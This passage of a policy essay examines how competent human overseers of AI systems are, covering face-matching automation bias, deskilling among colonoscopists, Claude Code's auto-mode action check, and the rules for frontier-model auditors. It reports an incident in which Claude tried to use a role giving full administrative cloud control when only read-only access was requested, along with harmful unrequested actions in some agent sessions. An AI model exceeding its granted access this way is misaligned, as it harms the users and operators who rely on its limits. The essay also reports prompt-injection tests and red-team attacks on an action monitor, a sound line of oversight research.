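Adding a second person doesn't always help either. In one flight simulation, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. The forensic laboratories' joint answers, by contrast, were better than those of individual experts. The laboratories had weeks to work on 20 pairs, and their teams included specialists. A cockpit crew has to act quickly and shares a display. The EU's rule that two people must separately verify each biometric match may therefore achieve more if both have time to make their own comparison.

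### What the screen and the workload do

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, measured how much people add to the accuracy of a good face-matching system. Their 160 participants first judged 40 pairs of faces alone and got 82.2% right. They then judged 40 more while seeing the verdicts of a simulated system, which they knew was 95% accurate, and got 91.3% right. The system made them more accurate, but they still averaged about three and a half mistakes in 40, compared with two for the system alone.

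Participants overturned the system's correct verdicts and failed to correct wrong ones. Those who trusted the system gained more from it than those who didn't, but they were still less accurate than the system alone. A warning about automation bias could therefore backfire in this job. A few participants reached 100% accuracy with the system's help, so some people could do the job. Participants' confidence in their own ability did not predict how well they did, so asking staff whether they feel competent would not have identified these people.

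A performance test could show whether reviewers make a system less accurate, provided it compared the system's accuracy with and without a reviewer. If nearly all reviewers reduce accuracy, the employer should change the review arrangement before buying more training.

One possible change is to hide the AI's verdict until the person has made a judgement. Carragher and colleagues note that earlier researchers got large gains by combining independent decisions from people and algorithms, but not when people saw the algorithm's answer first. In *Tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a similar arrangement for medicine, in which the clinician and the AI each assess a case before the AI synthesises the two assessments. A rule about overseers' qualifications can't bring about this change.

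Workload also limits what a competent person can do. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites experiments in which people got worse at spotting impostors during a single long session and under time pressure. Breaks may not prevent this, since *Face matching in a long task* reports that neither enforced rest nor switching desks maintained accuracy. The 2010 review found that people become complacent about automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. A regulator may therefore need to limit workload as well as set a pass mark.

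Errors are even harder to catch when they are rare. White and colleagues' test on recognition software included a match in half of the lists, but by one estimate only about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. An officer who checked 60 applications a day would see a fraudulent one about once every seven working days. People miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare, and *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that experienced security staff also fail to detect fake identity documents when these are uncommon. White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into officers' ordinary work. If officers learned the result each time, they would get feedback that they had not received in years of service.

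## Whether a competence standard can keep up with advanced AI

Planting known matches in a passport officer's queue works partly because comparing faces is much the same job every year, but the job of overseeing an AI agent can change within months. Training goes out of date, people may lose skills they hand over to the AI, the system may do more work than anyone can review, and some of that work may be too difficult for the overseer to judge. A competence standard that addresses one of these problems may not help with another.

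### Training for a system that has changed

Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software for its user. It used to ask the user's permission for each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several plans would run in "auto mode". In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

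An employer might have spent July teaching programmers to read permission prompts, but programmers on the new default saw far fewer of them. They now needed to know what the automated check tends to miss.

Test results can become outdated just as quickly. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's rival product, against malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. It used the versions available on 17 July. By the time Anthropic published the results three weeks later, OpenAI had updated the relevant safeguard, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could change the results.

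A law prescribing a course on permission prompts would have been out of date by the end of August, long before the two and a half years a threshold had to last to be worthwhile in the example based on Kaplow's reasoning. A law requiring 20 hours of training without specifying the subject would last longer, but employers could keep teaching the old material. A broad duty applies to the new version from its first day, provided the employer notices that the job has changed. Regulators could strengthen either approach by borrowing the American rule that nuclear plants must revise training when equipment or procedures change.

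A performance test also needs new material, but some of the old work can be reused. If the welfare office replaces the AI that reads benefit claims, the experts' answers to past claims are still correct. The office can run the new system on the same claims and see where it goes wrong. A better system makes fewer errors, so it is harder to find enough of them for the test. The table assumes that the office wants 40 genuine errors and that expert answers cost €60 per claim.

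| AI's error rate | Claims needed, on average | Cost of expert answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | €12,000 |
| 5% | 800 | €48,000 |
| 1% | 4,000 | €240,000 |

The better the AI, the more it costs to test the people who oversee it. The office could save money by inventing errors for the test, but these may be easier to spot than the real errors a good system still makes.

### Skills that people stop using

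Overseers need some of the skills used in the work that the AI does for them. A caseworker who hasn't worked out a claimant's income by hand for two years may no longer notice when the AI gets it wrong.

The best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

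Budzyń and colleagues worked from existing records and did not assign the AI at random, so a change in the season or the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

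| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well after they stopped using AI as before they started.

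The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Compared with the odds before using AI, the odds that an experienced doctor would find a growth afterward were 0.69 times as high in Poland (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 times as high in Norway (0.76 to 1.12). If the two measures behave alike, a real fall from 28% to about 25% would fit both results. The Norwegian doctors also knew they were in a trial, which may have kept them attentive. They had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were presumably still using it for other patients.

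Neither study measured whether doctors became worse at catching the AI's mistakes. A doctor who finds fewer growths unaided might still be good at dismissing false marks. But doctors need unaided skill to find the growths the AI misses.

Programmers may lose more skill than these doctors did. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and they presumably write less code by hand in that time. If people need to write code to stay able to read it critically, that ability could weaken, though studies of colonoscopy can't settle that.

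A degree can't show a decline in skill that begins ten years after graduation. A broad duty covers that decline in principle, but an employer who sees only AI-assisted results may not notice it. A repeated test can reveal it if people complete part of each test without the AI's help.

Suppose a caseworker who used to catch 80% of wrong recommendations now catches 63%, a loss of about a fifth, as the Polish doctors seemed to have. On a test that requires catching 28 of 40 wrong recommendations, the chance of passing falls from about 96% to 23%. If the loss were half as large, the caseworker would still pass about two times in three, so an annual test would be slow to detect a gradual decline.

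A rule requiring regular work without AI, like the rule that American reactor operators work a minimum number of shifts, might prevent the loss. But some of the burden would fall on other people. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps more often with AI, so a patient examined on a day without it might have been better off on another day. Practising on past cases avoids this problem, and the same cases can be used to test people.

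### Nine seconds per action

If an agent takes 400 actions an hour and one person has to approve them all, that person has nine seconds for each. Anthropic's announcement includes an experiment on how well people do this kind of work. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with how its automated check handled the same commands.

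| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check stopped 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of the check's 937, so the testers added almost nothing. They rejected only 5% of the commands the check missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. The numbers are small, but Edakoth and colleagues found a similar pattern in face matching.

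Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 400 actions an hour, the fiftieth prompt arrives after seven and a half minutes.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in showing that customers can safely stop approving each action. The testers were not risking their own projects, so real users might take more care. People who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rates for the experiment, so readers cannot calculate d′ for the testers or the check.

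There is weaker evidence of the same pattern in real sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

A reviewer who handles 400 approvals an hour has nine seconds for each, and requiring more hours of training would not change that. A broad duty could help, because an authority could argue that this workload breaches the EU requirement to give overseers the "necessary support", but the argument might not succeed.

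A performance test would reveal fading attention only if it were as long and monotonous as the job. Someone who passes a 20-minute test in the morning may be approving everything by eleven o'clock, so the employer should also plant dangerous actions late in ordinary shifts.

### Choosing where to look

Experienced users of Claude Code have already moved away from approving every action. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people use the tool, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. A summary on the site jc-aiwiki puts the figure at more than 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had stopped acting as a gate and become more of a switch.

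This change might reflect skilled supervision or growing complacency. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier, includes Anthropic's caution that some of the change may reflect people adjusting the default settings as they got to know the product. An interruption rate also doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. The agent's longest runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, so a supervisor who looks away can miss more.

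An overseer who no longer checks every output can do several other things, and each calls for a different kind of competence.

| What the overseer does | What it takes | How an employer could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Samples finished work | Careful judgement of single cases, and some statistics | Give them a batch with a known error rate and ask for an estimate |
| Sets limits in advance | Foreseeing which actions nobody can undo | Let them write an agent's permissions, then try harmful actions against those permissions |
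| Decides when to stop the system | Noticing that a pattern has changed | Replay a log that contains a real fault and see when they halt it |
| Judges evidence from another AI tool | Knowing how often the tool misses things and raises false alarms | Show them the tool's verdicts, some of them wrong, and ask which they would act on |

Sampling is good for estimating how often a system goes wrong but poor at preventing a rare disaster. A reviewer who spends a minute on each action can examine 60 of the 400 in an hour. Even if the reviewer never makes a mistake, a random sample of that size will miss 85% of the dangerous actions on average.

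Setting limits can prevent a disaster without anyone watching for it, but many people set them badly. In June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting it run certain commands without asking. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything, though the programmers who wrote them may well have known how to judge a single command.

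People also seem to pay more attention when they are asked fewer, larger questions. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to carry out a single action but 39% of the plans it proposes. The higher rate doesn't prove that they catch more errors, since they may reject a plan because they have changed their minds. Even so, an employer that wants scrutiny would probably do better to ask staff to approve ten plans a day than 3,000 commands.

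Automated checks can further reduce the number of commands an overseer has to review. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a check flags 89% of the dangerous ones and, for illustration, 1% of the safe ones. At 400 commands an hour, it raises about four flags an hour, which gives the overseer almost 14 minutes for each, enough to investigate properly. But only about one flag in 12 is real, so the overseer has to keep taking flags seriously after a long run of false ones.

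The overseer also never sees the 11% of dangerous commands that the check misses, about two a week in this example, so somebody has to test the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, did this for Anthropic by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen the check, and Apollo then tried it on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%.

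A certificate in AI literacy would be weak evidence that someone could interpret that 7%. They would need to know that the attacks were deliberately hard, that ordinary mistakes might get through more or less often, and that the figure could change with the next update. A broad duty can require this knowledge once the job needs it, but only if the employer has noticed that its programmers now supervise a checking system.

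### Work the overseer could not have done

More time doesn't help an overseer who lacks the knowledge to judge the work. In an incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude tried to use a role that would have given full administrative control of the company's cloud account. The command would have looked routine to a person who doesn't know how cloud permissions work, whether they spent nine seconds or an hour reviewing it.

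The automated check flagged that the role gave far more access than the request called for. An overseer who could never have spotted this may still understand it once someone points it out, and can look up the role to confirm it. In this way, AI assistance can extend what a person is competent to oversee.

But an AI tool that helps people oversee AI can also mislead them, as ChatGPT's altered suggestions misled the doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. A test of AI-assisted oversight should therefore include some wrong comments from the tool. It should also compare people's results with the tool's own, as Carragher and colleagues' face-matching experiment did.

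Such a test also needs right answers, which are hard to get if the work is beyond the experts too. Sometimes they can come from a source other than expert judgment. The PERFORMS scheme for mammogram readers uses biopsy results. A software company can insert a fault into a working program, and a bank can use old forecasts whose outcomes it now knows.

A performance test can't measure competence when there is no way to establish the right answer. Requiring a doctorate would exclude people who understand nothing of the subject, but it wouldn't show whether anyone with a doctorate could find the system's errors. A broad duty has an advantage here, at least in theory, because an authority could conclude that nobody has the "necessary competence" and that the organisation should not use the system for that purpose. An employer that has already bought the system is unlikely to reach this conclusion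 by itself.

The most useful skills may then be recognising what one can't judge and keeping the AI to tasks where someone can undo a mistake. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. People caught little in the experiment, but a person who reviews two important changes a week is in a better position to spot a problem than one who has just clicked through 50 prompts.

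### Who may evaluate the developers

A different kind of overseer checks the companies that build the most capable models. These overseers have to judge whether a developer's safety measures work, often for a model newer than any published test. Lawmakers have only begun to specify what they must know.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The laws in California and New York have no equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

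The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. But the audit provision doesn't specify how an auditor should demonstrate competence or to whom. It requires no degree, examination or minimum number of years' experience, and names no body to accredit auditors.

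The wording also describes the firm more than the people it assigns to an audit. An auditing firm that hired two specialists for an earlier project could argue that it has the required experience, even if neither of them works on the current one. The final report must list the personnel involved, which gives an outsider something to check, but the provision doesn't require the report to describe their qualifications.

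The audit covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law's requirements on safety frameworks and transparency. An auditor could do much of this by reading documents. Checking whether the developer's safety tests would detect a dangerous ability takes a different skill, which an experienced compliance auditor may not have.

Illinois's bill requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". According to *Illinois passes landmark AI safety bill requiring audits of AI companies*, critics objected that there were no nationally recognised standards for auditing AI, and industry groups feared that reviewers would have to make subjective judgements. Those groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but they have identified a real gap. Schuett and colleagues' case for starting with broad principles depends on close supervision by an expert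 regulator. Illinois has adopted the broad wording but lets the developer choose the auditor.

The law partly protects the auditor's independence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. But the developer can still hire a different auditor next year. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers, so an auditor who offends one could lose about a fifth of its potential clients.

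The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate organisation to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims now rely entirely on evaluations by the AI companies themselves or by vendors they select. Accreditation could give "demonstrated competence" a definite meaning, provided the accrediting body tests whether evaluators can find problems in AI systems. If it only reviewed their CVs and procedures, accreditation would have the same weakness as a diploma requirement.

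Demand for auditors is growing faster than agreement on what makes a good one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A short deadline favours firms that are available over firms that have shown they can do the work.

The proposed SAFE AI Act would instead rely on public employees. The discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use, according to Hashim and colleagues. Two rival bills would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. In announcing an earlier outline of the Act, the sponsors promised "an outside set of eyes" but did not mention what qualifications the evaluators would need (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer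 Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Working inside a developer would help evaluators keep their knowledge current, because they would see each new model and its failures before anyone else. But they would also depend on the company's staff to explain what they saw, and might come to share the company's assumptions. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, given how few developers there are. It warns, though, that under the federal framework it reviewed, a developer could release its model if the government missed the evaluation deadline. Even a highly competent team would then make little difference if it was too small to finish in time.

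Advanced AI has so few developers and such high stakes that the economics look more like those of nuclear plants than of welfare offices, and the government could afford to test evaluators individually. It could give each team a model with a planted fault, or a safety file with a serious omission, and check whether the team found it. It would need new faults for each generation of models, and people outside the developers would have to keep the answers.

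The SAFE AI Act draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The Center could specify the number of overseers, their qualifications, or the share of planted faults they must catch. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so a list of qualifications written into the law today would first apply to people overseeing models that don't exist yet.
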